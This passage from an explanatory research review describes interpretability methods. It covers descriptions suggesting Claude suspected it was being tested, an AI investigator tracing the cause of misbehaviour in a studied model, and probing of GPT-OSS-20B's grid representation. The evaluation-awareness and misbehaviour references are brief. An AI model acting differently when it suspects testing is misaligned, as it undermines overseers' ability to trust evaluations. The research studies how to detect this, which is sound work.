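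A description's claims about what a model believes are harder to check than its claims about a text. Some descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested when it had not said so. The researchers could not verify this directly, so they checked whether such descriptions became more common when suspicion seemed more likely. The descriptions appeared more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made a test more realistic. But they also appeared in two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing tests. The method may therefore sometimes detect that a conversation is about tests, rather than that the model believes it is being tested.

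These descriptions helped an AI investigator find the cause of the misbehaviour in Marks and colleagues' model, even without the training data that earlier investigators had used. It is less clear whether they suggest explanations that nobody would otherwise have considered. *Would this change your answer?* gave two older Claude models descriptions of four behaviours that the tool had helped to explain, including the answers in Russian, but not their causes. For every behaviour, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Choosing the right guess is often harder than producing it, and the tool did not help with that choice in the test with edited prompts.

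### Looking for a goal inside an agent

If an agent takes a wrong turn, it may not be trying to reach the target, or it may be mistaken about where the target is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to tell these explanations apart. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, and its prompt included a text map of the whole grid.

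The model's behaviour mostly fitted the goal of reaching the target. It made more mistakes on larger grids with more walls, but did equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid. It was also drawn to a key that opened nothing. It picked the key up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves on those grids were towards the key. The researchers suggest it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

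To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a probe, a small network that predicts the contents of each square from the model's activations. The probe was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the model and the target within two squares of their true positions, but was less accurate about walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the probe's map. The researchers concluded that an imprecise representation of the grid, rather than lack of a goal, explained a substantial share of the mistakes.

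Some of these matches must be luck. On an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the target, so a wrong move often fits a slightly inaccurate map. In mazes, where only one direction is right, the figure was 37.4%, compared with at most about 25% by chance. The probe's map also accounted for fewer of the model's moves overall (82.5%) than the real grid did (about 87%). We would expect the opposite if the model had been following the probe's map. The researchers think the map was too crude because it gave the model and the target one exact position each. Allowing several possible positions improved the fit, but it also gave every move more chances to count as right.

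The researchers also tried to show that the model uses this information by copying in activations from a grid where the model or the target was somewhere else. This changed its moves only when they replaced the activations in every layer, either at the text of the grid or just before the move. Replacing the activations in every layer at the text of the grid is close to giving the model a different grid. Replacing them in a single layer, at the kind of position where the probe had found the map, had no effect. The activations there contain information about where things are, but the experiments do not show that the model uses it to choose its moves.
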